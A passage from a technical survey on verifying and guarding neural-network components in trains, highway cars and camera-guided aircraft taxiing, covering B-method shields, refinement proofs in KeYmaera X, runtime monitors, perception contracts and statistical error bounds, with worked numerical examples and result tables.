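The invariants also don't ensure that the car reaches its target. An advanced controller could stop 200 m short and stay there. The two-cycle condition would remain true, so the decision module would never switch. Kobayashi and colleagues describe the controller as "goal-achieving", but the invariants ensure only that the goal remains reachable while the advanced controller is active.

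### Trains that read signals and look for the track

Researchers have also used the B method around learned components in other vehicles. Vu (2025), in *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models*, used a B model as a shield for a trained highway-driving agent and found that RSS made the agent safer. In trains, however, the learned component often recognises signals or obstacles in camera images, so the rest of the system depends on it for facts about the world.

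Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, studied a train that uses a neural network to recognise signals in a shunting yard. Earlier work had verified the steering system in B, assuming that the train perceives everything correctly. They connected the real network to the B model and added two kinds of protection. A shield uses a map of the signals to ignore detections where there is no signal, and stops the train if the network finds no signal where the map shows one. A certificate checker uses conventional image processing to look for the expected features of a signal, and rejects detections it cannot confirm.

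They ran 500 simulations of each combination:

| Shield | Certificate checker | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (model units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% | 6.4 |
| No | Yes | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Yes | No | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 63.0% | 216.8 |

Without protection, the network kept detecting stop signals that weren't there, and the train was safe only because it hardly moved. The checker removed every false detection but also rejected many correct ones, so the shield and checker together were less safe than the shield alone. In some runs, the network correctly read a signal as "go", and the signal then changed to "stop". The checker rejected the new reading, the shield no longer intervened because the train had already read that signal once, and the train drove past the stop signal.

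The images came from videos and did not show a continuous journey, so the percentages do not estimate the safety of a real train. But they show how little the proof of the steering system guarantees when its assumption about perception fails. In the pull-over, the fallback could act on a known position and speed whatever the advanced controller did, whereas if the train's perception system misses a stop signal, the controller receives nothing that would make it brake.

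In a different design, the network produces an answer that a simple program can check. Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, describes a test of this idea by the International Union of Railways. A network uses an image from one camera to propose where the free track runs. A safety controller uses a second camera to check that rails run along both sides of the proposed path. It also checks that they are parallel, 1,435 mm apart and within the permitted curves and slopes. It then calculates how far the path extends, or returns zero if a check fails.

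The developers trained the network on only 650 images from a train simulation game, and it was about 90% accurate. If the controller is correct, the network's errors make the train stop unnecessarily but do not endanger it. *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) uses the B method to develop the controller, so refinement covers the part on which safety depends.

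The calculated distance must always be shorter than the track that is actually free. Henon divides this requirement into smaller claims about the formulas, the code, the hardware and the world. A B proof can show that the code implements the formulas, but not that two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart are always a free track. Henon argues that nothing else in front of a train looks like this, but a low object lying between the rails could leave both of them visible. The design is a proof of concept, and its distance measurements are still poor.

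Trains also rely on data about the track, such as speed limits and the positions of beacons. In 2019, a French high-speed train crossed a turnout at 165 km/h where the limit was 100 km/h, and investigators later recommended using formal proof tools when evaluating how such data is validated. In *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language*, Lecomte and Germain (2026) used the language model Claude to write 82 rules for data in the European train control system. One rule requires beacons in the same group to be at least 5 m apart. People review what Claude writes, and a solver checks the data against the rules.

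The project involves no refinement, because the data is constant and there is no program to derive. The language model is also not part of the train. If it writes a rule incorrectly, the solver may approve bad data, so human reviewers have to establish that each rule matches the standard. Only 22 of the 82 rules come directly from the European specifications. Lecomte and Germain catalogued 147 requirements from those specifications and consider 43 of them checkable from the trackside data they use. Checking most of the others requires a model of the train's onboard computer, exact decoding of the beacons' messages or knowledge of how the railway operates.

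## A car on a highway: verifying, monitoring and shielding the same network

Developers can prove a network safe before using it, as in aircraft collision avoidance, or guard it while it runs, as in the pull-over. A challenge at ABZ 2025, a formal methods conference, let researchers try both on the same network. A group at the University of Düsseldorf supplied a written specification for a self-driving car on a highway, a simulator called highway-env and several trained networks. The main requirement was that the car never collides with another car. Prebet and colleagues, whose paper also contains the toy car example, proved a controller safe for the single-lane version. They then used this proof to verify, monitor and shield a network.

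### How much room the car needs

The model has two cars on a straight lane, one of them controlled by the network. Neither car reverses or exceeds a top speed V. The other car can change its acceleration at any moment and makes no effort to avoid a crash. The network's car makes a decision at least once every T seconds. It can always brake at a certain rate, but the other car may be able to brake harder.

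When the network's car is behind, the safety condition compares stopping distances, as the RSS rule does. Even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, the rear car's stopping point must be more than a car length behind the front car's.

Suppose the network is driving a car at 30 m/s behind a car at 20 m/s, and both can brake at 5 m/s². The rear car needs 90 m to stop and the front car needs 40 m. The gap, measured from the same point on each car, must therefore exceed 50 m plus a car length. That is enough only if the rear car brakes immediately. If it holds its speed for a second before the network can decide again, it needs another 30 m.

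In general, a car that accelerates at a for T seconds covers vT + aT²/2 in that time. The change in speed also lengthens its braking distance by a/b times the distance covered. The condition therefore adds

(a/b + 1)(vT + aT²/2)

to the gap that immediate braking would need. For T = 1 s, this gives:

| Action for the next second | Gap required, plus a car length |
|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 50 m |
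| Hold speed | 80 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 115 m |

The RSS distance for the same two cars is also 115 m, because RSS assumes that the rear car accelerates as hard as it can until it reacts. A safeguard that only compares the gap with the RSS distance would make the car brake when the gap is 100 m. The condition of Prebet and colleagues takes the chosen action into account, so it lets the car hold its speed at that gap.

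The model also covers a car approaching from behind, which the network's car can escape only by accelerating. Prebet and colleagues reuse the braking argument by taking the viewpoint of an observer moving at the top speed V, to whom a car accelerating to V appears to brake to a stop. Suppose V is 40 m/s, the network's car drives at 20 m/s, a car behind it drives at 30 m/s, and both can accelerate at 5 m/s². While accelerating to top speed, the front car falls back 40 m relative to the observer and the rear car falls back 10 m. The gap must therefore exceed 30 m plus a car length.

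Each case has its own safety theorem. Both theorems rule out a collision on trips of any length if the cars start far enough apart for the fallback action to prevent one. They cover only two cars, so they don't apply to a car with traffic close in front and behind, which might have to brake for the car ahead and accelerate for the one behind.

### Refinement as a formula

The proved controller chooses an acceleration, but the network outputs three numbers, one each for braking, idling and accelerating. The surrounding software carries out the action with the highest number and breaks ties in favour of the lower speed. Prebet and colleagues therefore wrote a second controller model with the network's interface. It gives the three outputs arbitrary values, derives the acceleration from them, and applies the same safety tests as the original controller.

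They related the two models in differential refinement logic, which extends the logic dL with formulas of the form α ≤ β. Such a formula is true in a state if, from that state, β can reach every state that α can reach. KeYmaera X can therefore prove a refinement like any other statement, under explicit assumptions, and then use it as a step in a safety proof.

One obstacle was that the new model changes three variables, y₁, y₂ and y₃, which the original controller never touches. The new model can end with y₁ = 7 when y₁ started at 0, and the original cannot, so plain inclusion fails even though both cars move identically. Prebet and colleagues solved this by letting the original model start by setting the three variables to anything:

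model(ctrl_NN) ≤ (y₁ := *; y₂ := *; y₃ := *; model(ctrl_e))

Here ctrl_e is the original controller and ctrl_NN is the one with the network's interface. Once KeYmaera X had proved this formula, it needed 1.2 seconds and no further arithmetic to show that the new model is safe when the car follows another car. The corresponding proof for the original controller had taken 14.7 seconds, more than half of it spent on arithmetic.

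The refinement proof does not involve the network's weights. The interface model contains the safety tests, so a network refines the model only if the network's outputs always pass those tests. ModelPlex turns the tests into a formula, and VerSAILLE turns that formula into a condition for a network verifier. Prebet and colleagues simplified the condition and proved in KeYmaera X that the shorter version is equivalent to the original. The equivalence assumes that the software reads the outputs correctly and resets the clock, and that the car controlled by the network is behind the other car.

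The short version of the condition always permits braking and permits the other two actions only if the gap is large enough. With the speeds from the example, the network must brake if the gap is between 50 and 80 m plus a car length. Between 80 and 115 m it may brake or idle, and above 115 m it may take any of the three actions.

### What the verifier found

The supplied networks could not be verified against this condition because their actions did not match the specification, in which the brake action slows the car. In the simulator's configuration, the brake action lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a simple controller then adjusted the car's speed towards the target. If the car was driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, braking reduced the target to 15 m/s and the car accelerated. The action for going faster could likewise slow the car down. Prebet and colleagues changed the configuration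 so that the actions set the acceleration directly, and trained a new network.

The new network had two layers of 256 units. In slides for their conference talk, Prebet and colleagues report that it completed 1,000 simulated trips without a crash. They then checked it with NCubeV, the verifier that Teuber and colleagues had built for nonlinear conditions. After 3.6 hours, NCubeV had found 14,917 regions of the input space where the network violated the condition.

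Prebet and colleagues started simulations from representative points in these regions to find out which violations could lead to a crash. They found 538 crashes in the simulator's normal traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, they found 3,593.

The network had little chance during training to learn about emergency stops. Traffic in highway-env follows the Intelligent Driver Model, originally developed to study congestion, and its cars rarely brake hard. The network also trained with full braking power, although the specification guarantees less. Prebet and colleagues suspect that the simulator also starts trips from only a small part of the permitted states.

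They trained another network to correct these faults. In every decision round, each of the other cars had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop, and 80% of the trips started in states from which the car could still avoid a crash. To make verification easier, they gave this network only two layers of 16 units. They also simplified the task by assuming that all cars brake at exactly 5 m/s².

| | First network | Retrained network |
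|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 trials behind a braking car | 996 | 0 |
| Cars covered by the verification | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found from these regions, normal traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from these regions, braking car ahead | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The retrained network did not crash in any of its 1,000 trials, yet the verifier still found thousands of situations in which it chose an unsafe action. If 1,000 independent trips end without a crash, the crash rate is probably below 0.3%, but only for trips that start in the same way. As with the airship network, verification also covered states that the simulator seldom or never produced.

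The higher crash counts come from starting points chosen because the network was already known to act unsafely there, so they do not show that retraining made the network worse. The two verifications also covered different situations. For the retrained network, Prebet and colleagues included up to three more cars further ahead and assumed that each car drives more slowly than the one in front of it.

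### Overriding an action or choosing another

Neither network could drive without protection, so Prebet and colleagues tested the first one with a runtime monitor and with a shield, both using the formula from ModelPlex. The monitor and the shield act differently when the network ranks an unsafe action first. Suppose the gap in the earlier example is 100 m plus a car length, and the network ranks accelerating first, idling second and braking third. The monitor rejects acceleration and hands control to the fallback controller, which brakes. The shield removes acceleration from the list, so the car idles.

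They ran 1,000 trips for each combination, all starting in states from which the car could avoid a crash. The reward, which the network learned to maximise, rises with speed and falls after a collision. In the braking environment, the car ahead makes an emergency stop and the network's car has only its guaranteed braking power.

| Environment | Measure | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
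|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | Reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Normal traffic | Crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Braking | Reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |
| Braking | Crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

In the braking environment, both safeguards eliminated the crashes and tripled the reward. In normal traffic, the monitor reduced the network's reward by about 5%, while the shield did not reduce it. The shielded car idled in 6.3% of its time steps, while the monitored car never did.

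The extra choice may not explain the whole difference in reward. The shield checks actions only while the car is inside the proved invariant and otherwise lets them through, whereas a monitor of this kind checks every action. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

A monitor works with any controller because it needs only the final decision. A shield needs a ranking of several actions, which a network with a single continuous output does not provide. Developers can also use a shield during training, so that the network never takes an action the proof excludes. In similar experiments, Vu left the shield out of training so that training would include the consequences of bad driving.

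### The model and the simulator

The shield uses Justified Speculative Control, which normally includes a second check that compares the car's observed surroundings with the environment model. If they do not match, the safety proof does not apply and the shield stops intervening. In early experiments, the simulator differed from the model so often that this check would have disabled the shield in most states. Prebet and colleagues replaced it with a weaker check of whether the car is inside the invariant. Even then, they had to loosen the speed limits because the simulator occasionally produced speeds below zero or above the maximum.

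The zero crash rates are test results, because the theorem rules out crashes in the model and the simulator does not follow the model closely enough for the theorem to apply to it.

Some of the crashes seemed to contradict the theorem. Braking would not have prevented 181 of the retrained network's crashes in normal traffic and 40 of its crashes behind a braking car. Prebet and colleagues traced these crashes to the simulator's time step. The model describes continuous motion, but the simulator approximates it in short steps using the Euler method.

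Suppose a simulator uses steps of a tenth of a second, and in each step moves a car at its old speed before reducing the speed. A car braking at 5 m/s² from 30 m/s then takes 91.5 m to stop instead of 90 m, and one braking from 20 m/s takes 41 m instead of 40 m. The difference between the two stopping distances is therefore 50.5 m instead of 50 m. If the gap is 50.3 m plus a car length, the cars collide in the simulation but not in the model. With steps of a hundredth of a second, the difference falls to 50.05 m and the collision disappears. In the real experiment, finer steps also removed the spurious crashes, but almost all the crashes that the network had caused remained.

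The simulator also made it easy to introduce new mismatches. Its configuration takes the lowest and highest acceleration as a pair of numbers. If a developer enters the three actions −5, 0 and 5 instead, the simulator spaces the actions between −5 and 0, and the car can never speed up. Python, the simulator's language, does not report an error.

The refinement proof relates one written model to another and covers a simulated or real car only as far as that car behaves as the model describes, so none of these problems is a mistake in the proof. If braking always slows the car in the model, a network can pass every check against that model and still fail in a car whose brake action sometimes speeds it up.

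Prebet and colleagues treated the model as correct and the simulator as wrong, but they acknowledge that this is not always justified. They could instead have written a new model for a car with a target speed. The challenge's specification supported their decision to trust the original model, but many projects have no such document.

They conclude that highway-env in its present form is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. A simulator used for this must show the full range of behaviour the model permits, including rare behaviour such as emergency stops.

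### What other approaches to the challenge guarantee

Other researchers protected or analysed the same kind of car with different tools. *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, by Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, presents an enforcer that replaces a network's action when a rule requires it. *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, by Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), presents a shield that runs a model checker on the network's ranked actions and takes the first that passes. In *On The Road Again (Safely)*, Betancourt and Castiglioni (2025) used Stark, a tool for analysing systems under uncertainty. The shield in Vu's thesis, which restricts the network to actions that a B model permits, came before the challenge and helped inspire it.

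| Work | What the proof or analysis establishes |
|---|---|
| Prebet and colleagues | No collision between two cars in the model, on trips of any length, if every action passes the tests |
| Bombarda and colleagues | The enforcer gives the output that its rules prescribe |
| Tran and colleagues | The chosen action meets a safety requirement in the model until the next decision |
| Betancourt and Castiglioni | Statistical evidence of how well a controller withstands disturbances |
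| Vu | Crash rates in simulation, without a complete proof |

Bombarda and colleagues proved, for example, that if the gap is no larger than the RSS distance, the enforcer's next output is "slower". Their formal model does not describe how the cars move, so the proof does not imply that the cars stay apart. They state that the enforcer cannot guarantee a safe state in every situation. They used the networks supplied with the challenge, and if they also kept the supplied configuration, "slower" only lowered the target speed, which did not always slow the car.

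The enforcer still worked well in tests. Crashes ended 210 of 400 runs without it and 1 of 800 runs with it. The one crash with the enforcer happened on a three-lane road with a network trained to cause collisions. The car could observe only the four nearest vehicles ahead, so it detected a vehicle in its own lane too late to react. No crashes occurred when the enforcer made two decisions per second instead of one.

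The tests also show how much a safeguard's usefulness depends on the network. The most cautious version of the enforcer kept the distance that a car at top speed would need behind a stationary one. With it, the ordinary network drove the car only 80 m in 100 seconds, compared with 970 m without the enforcer. Once no car was in sight ahead, the enforcer stopped intervening, and the ordinary network slowed the car to a halt. With the same enforcer, the network trained to cause collisions drove the car 1,340 m because it always tried to speed up.

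Tran and colleagues keep their model checker fast by checking only as far as the next decision. They require the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, to be at least two seconds. A car that meets this requirement cannot always keep meeting it. For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s, 20 m behind a car travelling at 20 m/s, has a time to collision of exactly two seconds. If both cars then brake at 5 m/s², the gap keeps closing at 10 m/s and they collide two seconds later. The condition of Prebet and colleagues excludes this state because it requires a gap of 50 m, enough for the rear car to stop whatever the front car does.

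Betancourt and Castiglioni used statistical model checking, which estimates whether a property holds by running many simulations. The method can cover disturbances that are hard to include in a proof, but its estimates depend on how often the simulation produces each disturbance. The trials of the retrained network showed how many failures such sampling can miss.

Vu compared two versions of the B shield on a three-lane road. One used fixed distances, such as 40 m before the car may accelerate, and the other used the RSS distance. The table gives the percentage of crash-free runs out of 1,000 for each combination, with each run lasting up to 60 seconds.

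| Network | No shield | Fixed distances | RSS distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Higher penalty for crashes | 98.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Rewarded for speed, lane changes and crashes | 0.5% | 23.9% | 98.7% |

The shields seem almost equally good with the two ordinary networks. The weakness of the fixed distances became clear only with a network whose goal was to crash. A test meant to take the place of a safety proof therefore needs a network that favors dangerous actions.

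Even the RSS shield did not prevent every crash. Most of the remaining crashes happened at top speed, when the car needed more distance to brake than it could detect ahead. At 40 m/s, a car that reacts after one second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 200 m to stop. According to Bombarda and colleagues, the simulator does not report vehicles more than 200 m away.

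## Aircraft taxiing by camera: contracts for perception

The proof for the car pulling over assumed exact measurements of position and speed. An aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera gets its position from a neural network, so any proof about its steering depends on the network's accuracy. Boeing has developed an experimental system of this kind. Its network, TaxiNet, takes a 360 × 200 pixel colour picture and outputs the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and the angle between its heading and the centreline in degrees, which a controller uses to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline and must never turn more than 35° away from it, because a larger angle would make the aircraft hard to manoeuvre.

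### Why nobody can write the network's specification

For TaxiNet, a condition like the crosswind network's ψ would start "if the picture shows the taxiway from 2 m left of the centreline", and no formula over pixels expresses that. Each picture consists of 216,000 colour values, and the same position produces different pictures in sunshine, in rain and with a dirty lens.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) proposed contracts that cover only parts of the input space. Developers group training inputs that share a correct label and verify that the network gives this label to every input in a region around the group. For a network that gives aircraft turn advisories, this method proved 177 regions safe, though for 52 of them it ruled out only particular wrong advisories. A contract for a traffic-light camera could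 likewise allow the network to confuse green with yellow but not red with green. However, a proof about the region around known pictures does not cover pictures elsewhere, and the proposal left open how such contracts relate to the safety of the whole vehicle.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that safety requirements concern objects and distances rather than pixels. Developers can therefore specify how a perception network's outputs should relate to the true state of the world, even though they cannot describe its inputs.

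### Working backwards from a safe aircraft

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) leaves the camera and the network out of the analysis and calculates which network outputs would keep the aircraft safe. Its simplest model divides the taxiway into three strips, with the centre strip extending 2.7 m to either side of the centreline, and divides the heading into left, straight (within about 11.7°) and right. The network can therefore give nine estimates, and the controller responds to each by going straight or turning left or right.

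They first check the model with perfect estimates and find no errors, so the controller itself is sound. They then allow the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and calculate the weakest assumption, the set of all sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe:

1. Add an error state for leaving the taxiway or turning too far.
2. Work backwards from it, and mark as errors all states from which the aircraft would reach it before the network gives another estimate.
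3. Combine the states that the same sequence can lead to, and count the combination as an error if any of its members is one.
4. Remove the errors. The sequences that remain form the assumption.

The assumption is "weakest" in the sense that a network keeps the modelled aircraft safe if and only if its estimates satisfy the assumption. By the assume-guarantee rule, we then only need to show that the network's estimates satisfy it.

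From the same calculation, Păsăreanu and colleagues derive local specifications, which list the safe estimates for each true position. The model's aircraft can reach seven positions:

| True position | Safe commands | Safe estimates out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, heading straight | Any | 9 |
| Centre, heading left | Straight or right | 6 |
| Centre, heading right | Straight or left | 6 |
| Left strip, heading straight | Straight or right | 6 |
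| Right strip, heading straight | Straight or left | 6 |
| Left strip, heading left | Right | 3 |
| Right strip, heading right | Left | 3 |

In the last case, the safe estimates are "right strip, heading right", "centre, heading right" and "right strip, heading straight". Two of these are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left. The specification permits errors that don't affect safety, which an ordinary accuracy test would count.

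### Testing and monitoring with the assumption

To test a network against a local specification, developers choose a picture whose true position is known and check whether the network's estimate is on the list. They could also accept any listed estimate during training, though Păsăreanu and colleagues leave this to future work. A network that met the local specifications for every picture would satisfy the whole assumption, but tests cover only some pictures.

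A runtime monitor cannot use these lists, because the aircraft has no independent measurement of its true position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore calculate a second assumption that refers only to the estimates. This assumption has 7 states, while the model of the controller and aircraft has 99. With 101 strips instead of three, the counts are 301 and 92,709, and the calculation takes 82 seconds.

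The numbers 7 and 301 equal the number of positions the aircraft can reach in each model. In both models, each estimate determines a command, and each command determines the next position. The monitor can therefore work out the aircraft's current position from its starting point and the commands so far, and it rejects any estimate that would steer the aircraft into an error from there.

This lets the monitor guarantee safety whatever the network outputs, but it also makes the guarantee depend heavily on the aircraft model. A gust of wind or a slippery surface could move a real aircraft away from the position the monitor calculated. If the model included such disturbances, fewer sequences of estimates would be guaranteed safe. There might even be none, and Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that an assumption about the estimates alone can be empty.

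### How often the network breaks the assumption

To find out how often the monitor would intervene, they used results from running TaxiNet on 11,108 pictures with known positions. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, give the details. For the heading, the results were:

| True heading | Pictures | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
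|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

They suggest that the camera's position may explain why the network performs better when the aircraft is heading left. A model checker can use these frequencies in place of the camera and the network.

With the published frequencies for the three-strip model, the network gives an unsafe estimate about 26% of the time when the aircraft is in the right strip heading right, and 3% of the time when it is in the left strip heading left. If the aircraft starts on the centreline and the monitor stops it at the first violation, it has about an 8% chance of stopping within two decisions and a 49% chance within ten. Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the probability of stopping approaches 1 over time for both versions of the network they analysed, though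 more slowly for the more accurate one. The monitor keeps the modelled aircraft safe, but with this network the aircraft would rarely complete a long taxi.

The closed-loop study also tested a different safeguard, based on patterns inside the network that had accompanied large errors in earlier tests. If a picture produces such a pattern, the system takes another, and it stops after ten failures in a row. About 82% of the pictures passed this check. The heading estimate was correct for 76% of those, up from 70%, and the calculated risk of leaving the taxiway fell. But the calculation treats each new picture as independent, which makes ten failures in a row extremely rare. If low sun spoils one picture, it will probably spoil the next ten too.

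### Perception contracts

*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) developed a form of contract for continuous positions. A perception contract is a set of pairs, each consisting of a true state and an estimate. It may include a pair only if the controller, acting on that estimate in that state, preserves the system's invariant.

The toy car shows why the permitted error depends on the state. With T = 1 s and a position reading q, its controller sets v = −0.8q. After one second, a car that starts at p is at p − 0.8q, which is positive if q < 1.25p. This inequality is the perception contract. The reading must be less than 2.5 m too high at 10 m and less than 0.25 m too high at 1 m. A reading that is too low is always safe. A fixed error limit of 0.5 m would be needlessly strict at 10 m and too loose at 1 m, where a reading of 1.5 m would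 send the car 0.2 m past the wall.

Astorga and colleagues prove that the system with the camera is safe under three conditions. The invariant must hold with perfect perception, the environment model must include everything the real environment can do, and the network must satisfy the contract in every state the system reaches.

Their tool, Perceptor, constructs contracts from pictures with known true states. A learning algorithm proposes a formula that includes all the safe estimates the network gave for these pictures. A solver then looks for pairs of true state and estimate that satisfy the formula but would break the invariant. If it finds one, the algorithm must propose a new formula that excludes it. In some cases, the solver returned only spurious counterexamples, and Astorga and colleagues accepted the contract without a complete proof.

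They applied the tool to a car in a lane 4 m wide and to a farm robot driving between rows of maize 0.76 m apart. When the car was at the edge of its lane and facing outwards, the network often failed and the controller drove the car off the road. The network does not satisfy a contract for such states, because the contract can allow only safe estimates. They also relaxed the invariant near the centre of the lane, where it had required the car to keep getting closer to the centreline. This was too strict because a tiny error in the estimate could place the car on the wrong side of the line and make it steer away.

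Astorga and colleagues state that nobody can formally prove that a real network satisfies such a contract. Later work examines how conformance depends on external conditions. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which studies automated landing, lists lens flare and the direction of the light among the influences on the image. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) look for the range of conditions in which a landing system remains stable.

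### One minute of taxiing

Tests show how often a network breaks its contract, whereas the safety theorem requires the contract to hold in every frame. *GUARDIAN* (2026) models an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and updates its steering every 0.1 s, so in one minute it covers 300 m and processes 600 frames. Suppose each frame satisfies the contract with probability 0.999 and failures are independent. The probability that all 600 do so is

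0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

To raise this to 0.999, the network could fail in only about one frame in 600,000.

The same network would be much more useful if the system proof allowed for some failures, since the probability of at most three failures in the minute is about 99.7%. Allowing for some is realistic because the aircraft moves only half a metre per frame. If it is within 5 m of the centreline, it cannot cross the 8 m limit within six frames, though it also needs room to turn back.

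Failures are unlikely to be independent, however, because successive frames show almost the same scene. Suppose the network still fails in one frame in a thousand, but in bursts of 20. About 97% of all minutes would then contain no failures, far more than the 55% calculated above. In the other 3%, the estimates would be wrong for two seconds while the aircraft travelled 10 m, possibly enough to leave the taxiway. If failures were independent, 20 in a row would practically never happen. A proof that tolerates three isolated failures doesn't cover such a burst, and nobody can tell from the failure rate per frame whether bursts occur.

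Without any assumption about independence, developers can only add up the failure probabilities. The chance of at least one failure in the minute is then at most 0.6, so the chance of none is at least 0.4. Even this calculation requires a failure rate that applies to those frames, and an attacker could make that rate meaningless. In one *GUARDIAN* simulation, small deliberate changes to the observations led an unprotected aircraft to violate its safety limits.

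### Error bounds for a whole run

Conformal prediction calculates an error bound from test results without assuming a particular distribution of errors. Developers measure N errors and sort them from smallest to largest. With probability at least 1 − α, the next error is no larger than the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For N = 999 and α = 0.001, the bound is the largest of the 999 errors.

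The method requires the measured errors and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Successive frames from one run are not exchangeable, but whole runs can be. Suppose developers record 19 taxi runs and note the largest error in each. The probability that no error in the next run exceeds the largest of these 19 values is at least 95%, however the errors within a run depend on each other. If the developers instead calculated a separate bound for each of 600 frames and added up the failure probabilities, they would need at least 11,999 runs for the same overall probability.

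A single error bound for the whole run has to cover the worst moment, which can make the system proof too pessimistic. Errors often depend on the system's state; for example, images may blur at high speed. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the possible states into regions, each with its own bound. It then uses reachability analysis to calculate where the system could go if its errors stayed within these bounds.

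They tested the method on a simulated car that uses images to climb a hill and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. In both cases, the sets of reachable states were much smaller than those calculated with bounds that varied only over time. The results apply to a fixed number of steps and to starting states and perception errors like those in the recorded runs. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies conformal prediction to a version of the taxiing task with 15 positions.

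Other researchers replace the camera with a learned model that generates images, so that a verifier can analyze every step from position to image to steering command. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) compares such a model with real test images for taxiing and emergency braking, and runs the verification on the braking system. The result depends on how well the generated images represent what a camera would record.

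### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

Most systems contain some parts that developers can prove correct and others that they can only test. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines evidence from proofs and tests. For each contract, the tool records a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds and a confidence in that bound. The evidence can be a proof in the theorem prover Lean, a set of simulations, or an assumption such as a manufacturer's guarantee.

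When the tool combines two contracts, it adds their failure probabilities and multiplies their confidences. If one contract holds with probability 0.99 and another with 0.96, both hold with probability at least 0.95. If the confidence in each bound is 99.9%, the confidence in the result is about 99.8%. This assumes that the evidence for one bound is independent of the evidence for the other, but the failures themselves can be dependent.

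The first case study is an automatic emergency brake that uses the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser sensor and a camera. Vin and colleagues assume that the radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, and that the laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow. When both are accurate, the median is too, whatever the camera reports, because the median lies between the two accurate readings or equals one of them. These conditions hold in 35% of the scenes, so the tool can concentrate its simulations on the other 65%.

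They proved that the controller brakes when the measured distance is too short, and assumed that full braking slows the car as specified with a probability of at least 99%. The second case study is a drone that has to keep its distance from a wall and the ground. After eight hours of simulation, the results were:

| System | Scenes covered without simulation | Bound from the combined method | Bound from testing the system as a whole | Confidence |
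|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake | 35% | 94.59% | 91.55% | 99.8% |
| Drone | 53% | 99.81% | 99.61% | 99.9% |

For the brake, the combined method gave a better bound after 15 minutes than testing the whole system did after eight hours. The Lean proofs for the brake took significant time to write by hand, while the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Lean checks both sets of proofs.

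The bound for the brake still allows the car to get too close in about one run in 18. The actual rate may be lower, but a regulator could not rely on that. The case study also uses a simulated camera, which adds a small random error to the true distance, instead of a perception network. It therefore shows how to combine evidence rather than how safe a real camera system would be. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

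### A change of light or location

Statistical contracts apply only to conditions like those in which developers collected the data. The closed-loop study of TaxiNet assumes that the distribution of pictures stays the same and that the test pictures represent it.

Suppose a network breaks its contract in 0.1% of frames in ordinary daylight and 2% in low sun, and 1% of the test pictures show low sun. The overall failure rate is about 0.12%, close to the daylight rate. But during a minute of taxiing in low sun, the network would fail in about 12 of the 600 frames. The average is correct for the mix of test pictures but a poor guide to that minute. At another airport, with different markings and surfaces, the tests would not give a reliable failure rate.

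Developers can write separate contracts for different conditions, but the aircraft then has to determine which contract applies. Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component report "unknown" or a degraded status when its assumptions fail or its uncertainty is too high. A taxiing aircraft could then stop. This helps only if the component can detect unfamiliar conditions. If it uses another network to detect them, that network has the same specification problem.

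A new controller can also change the mix of pictures the network receives. TaxiNet performs best near the centreline, probably because its training concentrated there. A controller that let the aircraft drift further to the side would produce more of the pictures on which the network does badly. Developers would have to measure the failure rate again, even though neither the network nor the airport had changed. Separate error bounds for each region reduce this problem if each region contains enough data.

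### Whether a probabilistic contract supports refinement

A network that meets its contract in 99.9% of frames does not refine it, because refinement allows no exceptions. The system proof still shows that every run in which the contract holds throughout is safe, so the probability of a safe run is at least the probability that the contract holds for a whole run. If the proof allows some failures, the lower bound is the probability that a run's failures stay within the allowed number and pattern.

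Developers can still refine the controller and the rest of the software exactly. If a contract holds with some probability, any weaker contract it refines holds with at least that probability, because every run that satisfies the stronger contract also satisfies the weaker one. But when developers combine several probabilistic contracts, the failure probabilities add up, much as the tolerances ε add up over a chain of approximate steps.

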